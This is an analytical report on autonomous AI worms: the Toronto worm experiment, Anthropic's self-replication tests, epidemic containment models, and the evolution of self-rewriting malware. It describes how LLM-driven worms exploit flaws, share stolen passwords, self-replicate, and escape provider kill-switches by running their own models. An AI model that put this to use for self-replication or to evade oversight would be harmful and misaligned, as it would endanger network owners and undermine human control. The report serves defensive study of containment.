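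The effect of having no defenders is harder to assess because the researchers also didn't make the worm hide its activity. It scanned the network openly, reused stolen passwords on many machines and made connections that a monitoring tool could have noticed. In a real attack, the company would be looking for such activity while the attacker tried to conceal it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reasonably calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation.

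Guan and colleagues argue that these limitations "do not constrain the threat class" because one system can combine reasoning about targets, copying itself and taking over computing power. This is mostly right as a claim about what is possible. The worm broke into 23 varied machines, which showed that a model can choose and write attacks well enough to spread. Adding antivirus software to the network wouldn't change what this showed. The claim about taking over computing power has weaker support, since the main runs did not use captured processors.

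These limitations also matter a great deal for the paper's prediction of disruptive changes in the economics of cybersecurity, which depends on how well the worm would do elsewhere. The paper bases this prediction on an attacker's ability to tailor attacks to many machines at almost no extra cost. Stolen computing power does make each additional attempt nearly free, but if almost every attempt in a defended network failed or raised an alarm, they would be worth much less to the attacker.

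### How outside experts responded

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He accepted that the approach is possible but doubted it would work reliably against even a minimally defended company. He also thought basic monitoring could catch some of its activity.

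Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, was more worried. He argued that defenders can't solve the problem by patching, because the worm will find another flaw when they fix one. He is right that no single patch would stop it. But the worm was built to use known flaws and common mistakes, and the paper gives no evidence that it can enter a machine that has neither. Patching and fixing settings would still protect the machines where people do it.

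The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* makes the broadest claim, describing every online device as a potential target. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, called a similar statement "technically correct and emotionally misleading". Any connected device with vulnerable software has been a potential target for decades. In the experiment, some vulnerable machines withstood dozens of attacks.

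Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are messy, with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that get in an attacker's way. He expects attackers to use AI for separate steps, such as choosing exploits or writing phishing emails, before they use complete worms. But messiness can also help attackers, because flaws tend to survive in old systems and inconsistent settings. Mike Wilkes, the security chief of Aikido Security, thinks it is safe to presume that attackers are already working on such tools, but he gives no example. Both men work for companies that sell security services.

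TechRadar's opinion piece *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* argues that the paper settles whether anyone can build such a worm. That is fair for a laboratory prototype, and Agee would probably agree. Agee disagrees with the piece about how much a prototype shows about attacks on defended networks.

### Peer review and later tests

The paper was under peer review when it appeared in June 2026. The researchers plan to release their test network once a journal or conference publishes the work, and the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the worm's code. Withholding the code reduces the risk of misuse but makes the results hard for others to check. An outside team would have to get access to the code or build its own worm, and if its own worm didn't match the results, that might only mean it was a worse worm.

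*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a related study from Anthropic in October 2026, examined whether models could spread across cheap household devices. It cites the Toronto paper as having shown that an agent can exploit a machine and copy a model's weights to it, but the Toronto researchers showed these two abilities in separate experiments.

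In Anthropic's main self-replication test, an agent had to spread across eight simulated Android devices, each of which it could enter through an unprotected connection. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. No other open-weight model tested could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help.

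Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model on one graphics processor was enough for the Toronto worm, probably in part because the worm had prepared tools for the steps its model kept getting wrong. The unnamed model may also have far more than 30 billion parameters, since 80 GB of memory can hold a compressed model several times that size.

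Guan and colleagues conclude that the framework around a model limits such attacks more than the model's ability does. Their installation tools clearly made a large difference. But they report results for only one model, and when that model found the right flaw and still failed, the cause was usually broken code, which a better model would presumably write less often.

Cheap devices also run models slowly. Anthropic linked 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, to run a model with 26 billion parameters. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of answers for each target.

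If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026. Larger models have improved quickly at similar tasks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a comment on an earlier study in which the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and that of OpenAI's from 0% to 33%. A worm can't carry those closed models, but open-weight models have tended to catch up within months.

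Anthropic's estimate of how fast and far such a worm could spread is much less certain. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) explains that the estimate is based on one type of device and one past botnet, Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that the findings matched other recent work but that nobody had independently verified them. He considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat at present than AI systems that act by themselves.

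## What would contain these worms?

Defenders contain a worm if they clean infected machines faster than those machines infect new ones. They can make new infections rarer, for example by fixing flaws, or shorten the time each machine stays infected. A simple model from epidemiology shows how much they need to do of each.

### The epidemic model

The model is a single equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

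Here, I is the number of infected machines and t is the time in days, so dI/dt is how fast I is changing. N is the number of machines that the worm could infect, so 1 − I/N is the share of them not yet infected. β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per day while all the others are still vulnerable. γ (gamma) is the daily rate at which defenders clean infected machines, so a machine stays infected for 1/γ days on average.

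Early in an outbreak, an infected machine infects β others a day for 1/γ days, so the reproduction number is R = β/γ. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.25, R is 2 and the outbreak grows.

An R just below 1 still allows a lot of damage. On average, one infection leads to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, including itself. That is 2 infections if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9.

The equation assumes a cleaned machine can be infected again, which is true if someone removes the worm but leaves the flaw. If R is above 1, the outbreak then settles with a share of 1 − 1/R of the machines infected, or half of them at R = 2. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of the Toronto worm can reinfect cleaned machines, so it could behave this way.

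If defenders also fix the flaw when they clean a machine, the worm can't reinfect it. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) made this assumption for WannaCry in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*. They also added a dormant state, because infected machines paused for irregular periods between attacks. For one WannaCry variant, *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) reports scores, where lower is better, of 76 for the model with reinfection, −45 for the one with permanent recovery and −166 for the one with a dormant state. The pauses slow an outbreak but don't change R, because a dormant machine later resumes its attacks.

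### How quickly would defenders have to clean up?

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines. Nobody was cleaning them, so γ was zero. Starting from one infected machine, the equation then gives an S-shaped logistic curve:

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt))

The worm reaches half the network when (N − 1)e^(−βt) = 1, so β = ln(N − 1)/t = ln(32)/5, or about 0.69 a day. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about once a day at first. To keep R below 1, γ must be above 0.69, so defenders would have to clean infected machines within about 1.4 days on average (1 ÷ 0.69).

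The logistic curve is only a rough fit because growth was initially linear, according to Guan and colleagues. At a steady pace, spreading from one machine to half of the network in five days takes about three new infections a day. After two days, the curve gives fewer than four infected machines, while steady growth gives about seven. After a week, the curve predicts 26, but the worm had started copies on an average of only 20.4 machines.

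The difference affects how quickly defenders have to act. If the first infected machine caused three infections a day by itself, they would have about eight hours to clean it. Once ten machines were causing those three infections between them, cleaning each machine within about three days on average would stop the growth. The first few hours therefore matter more than the 1.4-day figure suggests.

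The linear growth may come partly from the experiment's set-up. Each run had a limited share of the outside computers that ran the model, so ten copies could not necessarily attack ten times as fast as one. A worm that captured more graphics processors as it spread might grow more like the curve.

Even 1.4 days would be hard for many companies. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a study that applies epidemiology to ransomware, puts the historical median time between a break-in and its detection at about 200 days. Many of those intruders were presumably trying to stay hidden, which the Toronto worm did not do.

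A few forgotten machines can also raise the average sharply. Suppose security staff clean 90% of infected machines after one day but overlook the other 10% for 30 days. The average is 3.9 days, so R is 0.69 × 3.9 = 2.7 and the worm keeps spreading.

### Comparison with Slammer and WannaCry

Earlier worms left defenders far less time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of all vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The worm fitted into one 404-byte packet of data, and an infected machine could send packets without waiting for replies. The Toronto worm, by contrast, needs hundreds of answers from its model for each target.

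The table shows how quickly, on average, defenders would have had to clean an infected machine to stop each worm's early growth. This time is the worm's doubling time divided by ln 2 (0.69).

| Worm | Doubling time early in the outbreak | Average cleaning time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Toronto worm (2026) | About 1 day, from the rough fit | 1.4 days |

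Nobody can find and clean a machine by hand in 12 seconds. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. The Toronto worm is slow enough for people to respond if they notice it.

The best comparison with WannaCry comes from *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, in which Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released it ten times on a network of 50 virtual Windows machines. It infected all 50 in about 14 minutes on average. The Toronto worm took roughly 500 times as long to reach half of a smaller network. However, WannaCry could spread more easily because all 50 machines had the same flaw.

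WannaCry's growth was not exponential either, perhaps because 50 machines are too few to show it. Nearly 20% of the infections came less than 50 seconds after the attacking machine was itself infected. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate that isolating each infected machine within 50 seconds could protect nearly 80% of the others. Those 50 seconds would have to cover both detection and response.

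They also tested NotPetya, another 2017 worm, which scanned the network before attacking. It took more than 20 minutes to infect a second machine, and then the first machine infected all the others itself. Isolating the first machine during those 20 minutes would have ended the outbreak.

### Making new infections rarer

Defenders can lower β in several ways. For a worm that tries network addresses at random, *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) uses a formula that amounts to β = r × V/A. r is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per day, V is the number of vulnerable machines and A is the total number of addresses. Patching half the vulnerable machines halves V and therefore β. Limiting how many new connections a machine can make reduces r, so the worm takes longer to reach any given share of its targets.

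In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed A by making WannaCry search about 65,000 possible addresses instead of about 250, while keeping the same 50 machines. The outbreak took 1,614 seconds, nearly twice as long, although the machines were just as vulnerable.

Limits on connections would probably slow the Toronto worm less than worms that try many empty addresses. It first finds out which machines exist and then works on one target at a time, so few of its attempts go to empty addresses. Tools that look for machines with many failed connections would also find less evidence of it.

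Segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, should help against either kind of worm. According to Chernikova and colleagues, defenders can make an outbreak less likely by lowering the network's leading eigenvalue, a number that is higher when machines have more connections to each other. The eigenvalue is 32 if all 33 machines can reach each other, and 10 if the owner splits them into three isolated groups of 11. If the worm still infected machines at the same rate over each connection, the split would reduce β from 0.69 to 0.69 × 10/32 = 0.22.

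That estimate is optimistic. A copy that attacks one target at a time could spend more time on the ten machines it can still reach, so β might hardly change at first. But the outbreak would stop at 11 machines unless the worm found a way into another group.

Segmentation could also cut copies of the worm off from their model, since small devices depend on other infected machines to run it. If a camera can contact only the server that stores its video, the worm must also infect that server to use the camera.

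Controlling passwords matters because the Toronto worm's copies share the passwords they find. On three machines in the test network, the only planted flaw was a password that the worm could recover elsewhere. A different password for each machine would have kept the worm from getting in that way. Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero-trust" systems, which check identity and permission for every request, even from inside the network. A stolen password can pass a simple identity check, so the system would also have to require something the worm can't copy, such as a physical security key.

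### Why patching one flaw isn't enough

Slammer and WannaCry each spread by exploiting essentially one flaw. Microsoft had released a patch for Slammer's flaw about six months before the outbreak and for WannaCry's about two months before. Anyone who had installed the right patch was protected, so the main problem was getting people to install it.

The Toronto worm exploited different flaws on different machines. The next table shows how several changes would affect the rough estimate of β, assuming the worm spreads its attempts evenly across machines and fails on those that someone has fixed.

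| Change to the test network | β per day | Average cleaning time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.4 days |
| Fix one machine | 0.67 | 1.5 days |
| Fix 13 machines with flaws on a US government list | 0.42 | 2.4 days |
| Fix half of the machines | 0.35 | 2.9 days |
| Split the network into three groups (optimistic estimate) | 0.22 | 4.6 days |

The list in the third row is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records flaws that attackers are using. Guan and colleagues took 11 of their planted flaws from it, and two of the three recent flaws they used are also on it. A company that fixed everything on the list would therefore have removed planted flaws from 13 of the 33 machines.

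The fixes alone would not have contained the worm, but they would have made cleaning much more effective. If defenders cleaned machines within two days on average, R would be 1.4 without the fixes and 0.84 with them.

Many of the other weaknesses were set-up mistakes that no software company can patch, so someone has to find and correct them on each machine. Guan and colleagues suggest using AI to search for such weaknesses before an attacker does. The search could use the same techniques as the worm, but someone would still have to fix the flaws it found.

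A slow worm may also still be active when a new flaw becomes public. Attackers exploited a flaw in the programming tool Marimo, one of the recent flaws in the test, within ten hours of its disclosure. A worm that can use new information could try such a flaw from machines it already controls, even on targets it had failed to get into before. A fixed worm like WannaCry can't do this unless its author releases a new version.

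The worm's slowness therefore gives defenders time, but patching a single flaw is a poor use of it. That time may also shrink, because Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to speed up such worms. If everything the worm did became ten times faster, defenders would need to clean infected machines in an average of about three and a half hours instead of 1.4 days.

### Finding and cleaning infected machines

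Detection raises γ only if someone acts on it. The Toronto worm reused passwords on many machines, made regular connections over unusual network ports, and added new login keys to the machines it captured. A monitoring tool could look for all of these clues, but Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could use the model to find ways to avoid detection.

The clues are also harder to act on than Slammer's. Slammer used a port that few essential services needed, so network operators could block it with little disruption. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. A worm that logs in with valid passwords is similarly hard to block, since blocking every login would also lock out the staff.

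Signature detection could still help, because the Toronto worm's program usually stays the same from copy to copy. If a worm also rewrote itself, defenders would lose much of that advantage.

### Who can stop every copy at once?

Cleaning works on one machine at a time, but a single action can sometimes stop many copies. WannaCry is the best-known example. Before spreading, each copy tried to contact the same web domain and shut down if it got a reply. A researcher known as MalwareTech registered the domain, and copies that could reach it stopped spreading and encrypting files.

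In *WannaCry* (2017), his employer, Kryptos Logic, reported infections at about 100,000 internet addresses in the first two days after the registration and about 727,000 in two weeks. The number of infected machines could be higher or lower, because many machines can share an address and one machine can change its address. The company also reported that attackers repeatedly flooded the domain's servers with traffic. If the domain had gone offline, the worm would have started spreading again.

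Accounts differ on what contained WannaCry. *Bending the Curve* credits patching and network isolation with reducing R from about 2 or 3 to below 1. But Kryptos Logic, whose researcher registered the worm's kill-switch domain, was still seeing new infections on unpatched machines two weeks later. The company has an interest in crediting its own researcher, but the domain probably did more in the first few days, because it took effect without anyone having to update a machine.

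Programs that use language models have different control points, depending on where the model runs.

| Kind of program | Who can stop many copies at once | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that calls a remote model | The model's provider, by cancelling keys and accounts | The program itself and anything it can do without the model |
| Prompt worm | The company that runs the AI application, by filtering messages or requiring approval | Copies in other companies' applications |
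| Worm that runs its own model | Usually nobody | All copies, until defenders clean or isolate the machines |

Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google DeepMind also used the case to improve Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests, so that Gemini would refuse similar requests in future. This could stop someone from restarting the scheme with a new API key.

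The effect of cancelling a key depends on what the malware uses the model for. Synthetic Cancer needed a model both to rewrite its code and to write the emails that spread it, so losing access would have brought β close to zero for every copy. Without its key, PROMPTFLUX could still copy itself to other drives but could no longer rewrite itself, so a signature could catch it.

Attackers can also prepare for the loss of an account. The keys in PROMPTSPY can be replaced, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen hackers linked to China use software to register accounts automatically and to combine accounts from several AI companies. Canceling one account may therefore interrupt an attack only briefly. Google suggests that providers look for network activity typical of the services that combine accounts, which could expose many accounts at once.

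The company that runs an assistant can respond to a prompt worm by changing the assistant for all of its users. The company could use a detector such as the Virtual Donkey, limit what agents keep in memory, or require a person to approve each message. Approval and filtering lower β, while deleting the infected message from every mailbox raises γ.

### When the worm has its own model

Guan and colleagues call provider controls "structurally irrelevant" to stopping their worm because it uses a model on captured machines, where no company could cancel the worm's access. The attacker could also bypass any refusals built into the model.

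This means defenders lose an action that can affect every copy within minutes, including copies on machines that nobody has found. They also lose the evidence in requests sent to a provider. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an Iranian hacking group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the hackers' control server and an encryption key. Google used this mistake to disrupt the hackers' wider campaign.

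Defenders could still contain a worm that no AI company can switch off. Patching, blocking traffic and cleaning machines would still work against the Toronto worm because it needs vulnerable machines and connections between them. The same was true of Slammer and WannaCry, which no AI company could have switched off either.

This worm also has a weakness that Slammer and WannaCry did not have, because it has to capture a machine with a graphics processor large enough to run the model. A network's owner could isolate such machines and watch for unexpected use of their processors. If the worm failed to capture one, it would need a model outside the network, and blocking outgoing traffic could then cut every copy off from that model. The block would have to cover every machine, because copies can pass requests to each other and could all reach the model through one unblocked machine.

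Provider controls can still help against other malware, because most of the programs reported so far use a remote service. Guan and colleagues chose not to let their worm use any keys for AI services it found on captured machines. An attacker who did use them would get a better model for some tasks, but would again depend partly on a company that could cancel the keys.

### Tests against defended networks

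The estimates of β and γ above come from a network without defences, so they can't show how much any particular defence would help. Guan and colleagues cite a July 2025 assessment by Chen and colleagues, in which none of 17 models completed a whole attack against state-of-the-art defences. But models have improved considerably since then, and Guan and colleagues argue that tests like this underestimate models by giving them too little supporting software.

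They also cite contrary evidence from Lin and colleagues, who tested an AI agent system called ARTEMIS on a live, company-style network. It outperformed nine of ten professionals who test security by attacking systems. ARTEMIS relied on large closed models, and it was not a worm because it did not copy itself. The study doesn't measure how quickly a security team would detect and stop a real intruder.

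For prompt worms, the sandbox test on OpenClaw comes closer to what defenders need, because it compared the same attack with and without a security control. A similar experiment on the Toronto network could add segmentation, separate passwords or endpoint monitoring one at a time and measure how β and the cleaning time change. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network for this kind of work.

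## Can rewritten copies evolve without general intelligence?

Rewritten copies can evolve without general intelligence, at least in a laboratory. Tiny programs that copy themselves with errors have become better at copying, or at a simple game, within about a hundred generations. No one has published evidence of malware doing the same.

### What selection needs

Evolution by selection requires that copies differ, that later copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many further copies each one makes. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) applied these conditions to malware in *Darwin Inside the Machines*. They distinguish "cryptic variation", which changes how a virus looks, from functional variation, which changes what it does. Metamorphic viruses had plenty of cryptic variation, but apart from a few failed attempts, the researchers knew of no malware built to change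 its function from one generation to the next.

Cryptic variation can lead to selection if a scanner misses one version of a virus, because that version will leave more copies than the others. The paper therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that selection is impossible because every copy reproduces equally well. But the advantage lasts only if the version's descendants keep the appearance that the scanner missed, and a program that rewrites all of its code each time it copies itself doesn't preserve it.

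The table applies the three conditions to the programs described earlier.

| Program | Do copies differ? | Do later copies inherit the difference? | Does it affect how many copies follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Cancer | Yes | Not shown, because the chain ended too soon | Yes, in both directions |
| PROMPTFLUX | Designed to | They would, if rewriting worked | No evidence |
| Morris II | Only through copying errors | Probably, but not tested | Unknown, because any changed copy counted as a failure |
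| AgentWorm, sent as text | Yes | Yes, changes built up over several hops | Apparently, by making the text less effective |
| AgentWorm, sent as a link or add-on | No | Nothing to inherit | No |
| Toronto worm | Rarely | Not reported for edits to its code | Not measured |

Synthetic Cancer came closest to showing evolution among rewritten copies. One change stopped a copy from reproducing, so it had no descendants. Another removed a limit on how many emails a copy would answer, but the researchers stopped the experiment before that copy could have descendants.

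Prompt worms that fetch a clean copy from a server can't evolve by themselves, because each download erases any changes. Worms that rely on agents to pass on their text do vary, but Zha and Wang note that summarising and paraphrasing can remove the instruction to replicate. To address this, they had language models propose and test versions of the text before the attack. This was also a form of selection, but the researchers set the goal and controlled the process, which ended before the worm began to spread.

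When one copy of the Toronto worm finds a password, all the copies receive it, not just the finder's descendants. This sharing resembles inheritance, but it gives no line of copies an advantage over another.

### When a line of copies dies out

A single bad rewrite can end a program that only replaces itself, but a worm makes several copies and can keep spreading if some of them fail.

Suppose each working copy makes two new copies and then stops. Each new copy works with probability q, independently of the others. A working copy therefore produces 2q working copies on average, and the line of copies is certain to die out if 2q ≤ 1.

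If 2q is above 1, the line can still die out through bad luck while there are few copies. Let s be the chance that this happens to the line started by one working copy. Both of its new copies must then either fail, with probability 1 − q, or work but start a line that later dies out, with probability q × s. This gives:

s = (1 − q + qs)²

One solution is always s = 1. When q is above 0.5, the correct solution is the smaller one, s = ((1 − q)/q)². At q = 0.6, s is (0.4/0.6)², or about 44%, even though the number of working copies grows by an average of 20% per generation.

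| Chance that a new copy works (q) | Average working copies left by each one | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 0.74 | 1.48 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.3% |

The 0.5 in the first row matches Zimmerman and Zollikofer's guess for Synthetic Cancer, and 0.74 is the share of sound rewrites in Dristi and Dwyer's tests on harmless code. The result in the last row differs greatly from that of a program that only replaces itself, which would have lost more than half of its lineages after 14 rewrites at the same q.

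An attacker can also start with more copies. Ten separate lines at q = 0.6 have only about a 0.03% chance of all dying out (0.44¹⁰). In a real outbreak, q also depends on how often defenders miss a copy. If 95% of rewrites worked but defenders stopped half the copies, q would be 0.475 and the line would die out. The formula also assumes an endless supply of new machines, so it overestimates the worm's chance of survival in a small network.

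### Why survival is not adaptation

A line of copies can survive for a thousand generations without improving. In the example, q stays the same throughout, so the last copy spreads no better than the first.

Adaptation requires some copies to have a higher q and pass it on. Suppose one in a hundred copies has a q of 0.66 and the rest have 0.6. The better copies leave an average of 1.32 working copies each and the others leave 1.2, a 10% advantage per generation. If descendants inherit the higher q, the better copies will make up about half of a large population after 48 generations. After seven generations, the most the Toronto worm reached in a week, they would make up only about 2%.

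If the more successful copies were just lucky, for example because they landed on machines without antivirus software, their descendants would not inherit the advantage. A worm may therefore spread faster in its second week without having evolved, because it found weaker machines or collected more passwords.

### Digital evolution before language models

Biologists and computer scientists have studied evolving programs for decades, mainly to learn about evolution. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the best-known systems. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray introduced in 1992, self-copying programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. Parasites emerged that used other programs' copying code instead of carrying their own. Avida gave each program its own memory and a place on a grid. It rewarded programs for performing logical operations,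 and some evolved to perform complex ones.

Self-replicating programs in Avida evolved complex functions within days, provided that simpler functions could serve as steps towards them. These programs weren't intelligent, so selection doesn't need intelligence.

Evolution doesn't need a language model to make the changes, either. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) starts with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and occasionally replaces a random byte in one of them. When two programs interact, the computer runs their combined code, which may copy one program over the other. Programs that copy themselves tend to spread. The experiment also makes programs that solve a mathematical task more likely to interact, to study how copying and problem-solving develop together.

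The designers of these systems chose instructions that could tolerate random changes, an advantage that malware doesn't have. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, between several per cent and tens of per cent of mutations in such systems leave a program that works. The machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a per cent of its instructions. A single altered instruction can send a program to the wrong place in memory, and an altered character in a script can stop the script from running.

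Harmless mutations matter because useful ones are rare and may depend on earlier changes. If almost every mutation is fatal, a lineage has no chance to accumulate these changes. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the ideal share of harmless mutations at 10% to 40%. They suggest that malware could get closer to that range by taking in whole working functions instead of changing single instructions.

Accidents have occasionally produced viable variants. A fault in Microsoft Word once randomly corrupted macro viruses (viruses written in a document's scripting language) and created thousands of versions. The viruses' error handlers let them skip many of the damaged parts, so a version could survive as long as its copying command was intact. But these were one-off corruptions, and nobody followed the variants through many generations of selection.

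### A recent experiment with tiny models

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives the best current evidence that very narrow programs can evolve. Each program in the study is a small language model with a "genome", a text that is also a program. Running the genome trains a new model on its text, and the new model then writes out the text for the next generation. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes copying errors, which are the mutations.

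Hintze first followed one line for three generations. Of its 60 copies, 43 were exact and 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. In one case, the program saved the new model under the wrong name, so the next step couldn't find it.

The next version had 48 extra lines that controlled the training, and it skipped any line it couldn't read. An error could change the program slightly without breaking it. At first, the program copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Hintze had 100 of these programs compete, each with the same amount of computing power for training and making copies. After 16 generations, exact copies made up 92% of the total. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 working programs in the last generation had inherited both.

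These models had about 27,000 parameters, millions of times fewer than the largest chatbots, so general intelligence did not drive the improvement. But it did help start the process, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genomes. When Hintze had other models write a genome from a description of the task, five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

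In another line, selection acted only on how well a small controller caught or avoided falling blocks. The controller performed perfectly after 107 steps. The same selection procedure worked about as fast without a language model, so the model did not speed up adaptation here. Meanwhile, other parts of the program deteriorated. An error in the training code doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and selection did not remove it because resource use wasn't part of the score.

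Through this drift, a worm could lose a limit that its author wrote into it, such as a date on which it should stop. The limit doesn't help the worm to spread, so selection would favour copies that had lost it. The harmful payload could disappear in the same way. Iliopoulos and colleagues think that evolving malware might mostly turn into harmless forms, as they say often happens in biology. A worm without a payload could still be hard to remove.

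### Selection can also stop evolution

Hintze's programs did not always improve. In an early experiment, selection favoured programs that used little computation to reproduce, whether or not their copies worked. One mutant used very little because it barely trained its offspring, and it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in the 17th generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the whole population died out in the next generation.

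Hintze also tried copying the models' weights directly and making small random changes to them, which requires no training. Populations improved a little and then stalled, and at the highest mutation rate most of them died out. Twelve survived because the instruction that altered the weights had by chance become a comment, which the computer ignores, so mutation stopped. Copies without mutations were never broken, so they took over, but their descendants could no longer adapt.

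Self-rewriting malware could lose its ability to rewrite for the same reason. At q = 0.74, a worm that makes two rewritten copies leaves 1.48 working ones on average, while a worm that copies itself exactly could leave two. Even if scanners never caught rewritten copies, they would have to stop more than 26% of exact copies before rewriting left more working copies. Where scanners are weak or absent, selection should therefore favour worms that have stopped rewriting themselves.

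### Changes made by a language model

A model trained on working code rarely makes the kind of error that broke Hintze's genomes. The share of sound rewrites in Dristi and Dwyer's tests was well above the 10% to 40% that Iliopoulos and colleagues recommend. But evolution also needs new behaviour for selection to act on, and rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour don't provide any.

Rewritten copies can evolve only if the model can change what a program does without breaking it. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to edit a plain-language description of a program and then turn the description back into code. Among changes that altered a program's behaviour by the same small or moderate amount, those made through language preserved more of the original program's performance than the others.

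Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when selection acts on such changes. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the programs, which can't run outside the game. On average, a program that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of 294 programs written by people. With 1,000 rounds of modification and selection against each opponent, the researchers produced a set of specialized programs that together beat 89.1%.

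Part of this gain came from having more attempts. When the researchers took the best of eight attempts without modifying any of them, the model's programs together beat 22.1% of the opponents. They did not report the result for the best of a thousand. Most of the specialists also did poorly against other opponents. On average, a specialist beat or drew with 27.9% of the human programs.

The researchers then ran a longer contest in which each new program had to beat all the previous winners. Over successive rounds, the winners did better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one beat or drew with 84.5% of them. This is adaptation in the full sense, because the improvements built up across rounds and worked outside the conditions that produced them.

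This experiment is still far from a worm that evolves on its own. The researchers defined success, and their software decided which programs to keep. The model worked from outside the game, the programs couldn't call it, and the winners didn't produce the next generation themselves. Hintze makes the same distinction between a language model that supplies mutations and one that itself reproduces.

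### Where does the adaptation come from?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, published a paper in April 2026 on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes their view that such systems "might pose risks long before" they reached human-level intelligence. The best argument for this is that selection produces drug-resistant strains of viruses, even though viruses can't plan. If narrow software met the three conditions for Darwinian evolution, it could also become hard to control, even if nobody designed it to and it couldn't plan.

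The abstract of their paper, on The Living Library, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines this. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that current uses of evolution in AI development are breeder scenarios, because people set the tests and control reproduction. Core War fits this description well. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a chatbot has no evolutionary interest in deceiving people, because deceiving them doesn't affect how common it becomes.

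A worm that copies itself successfully becomes more common, which is the feedback that Boudry finds missing in chatbots. Boudry's argument is therefore a good one about chatbots but doesn't apply to worms. But current worms mostly lack useful variation that their descendants inherit.

Boudry also points to computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment. They have spread since the 1980s, some of them polymorphic, and neither attackers nor defenders have won the arms race. This is reassuring about the strength of defences. But the experiment has hardly tested evolution, because those viruses varied almost entirely in appearance, and people wrote the new functions.

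The opposing view is that any adaptation by today's programs comes from a broadly capable model or a human author rather than from selection. The Toronto worm is the strongest evidence for this view, because it adapted its attacks without evolving. Guan and colleagues credit that adaptation to the model's decision-making and the framework around it, both present from the start. They report no evidence that inherited code changes make a fifth-generation copy attack better than a first-generation one.

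The time required also supports this explanation. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite bacteria that evolved the ability to use a new food source after about 31,500 generations, and expected malware to reach that number within weeks. A program that rewrote itself every hour would need 3.6 years. The Toronto worm, which averaged 5.1 generations a week, would need nearly 120 years. A language model can make larger changes than a random mutation, so far fewer generations might be enough, but most outbreaks would still have to last much longer than the experiments so far.

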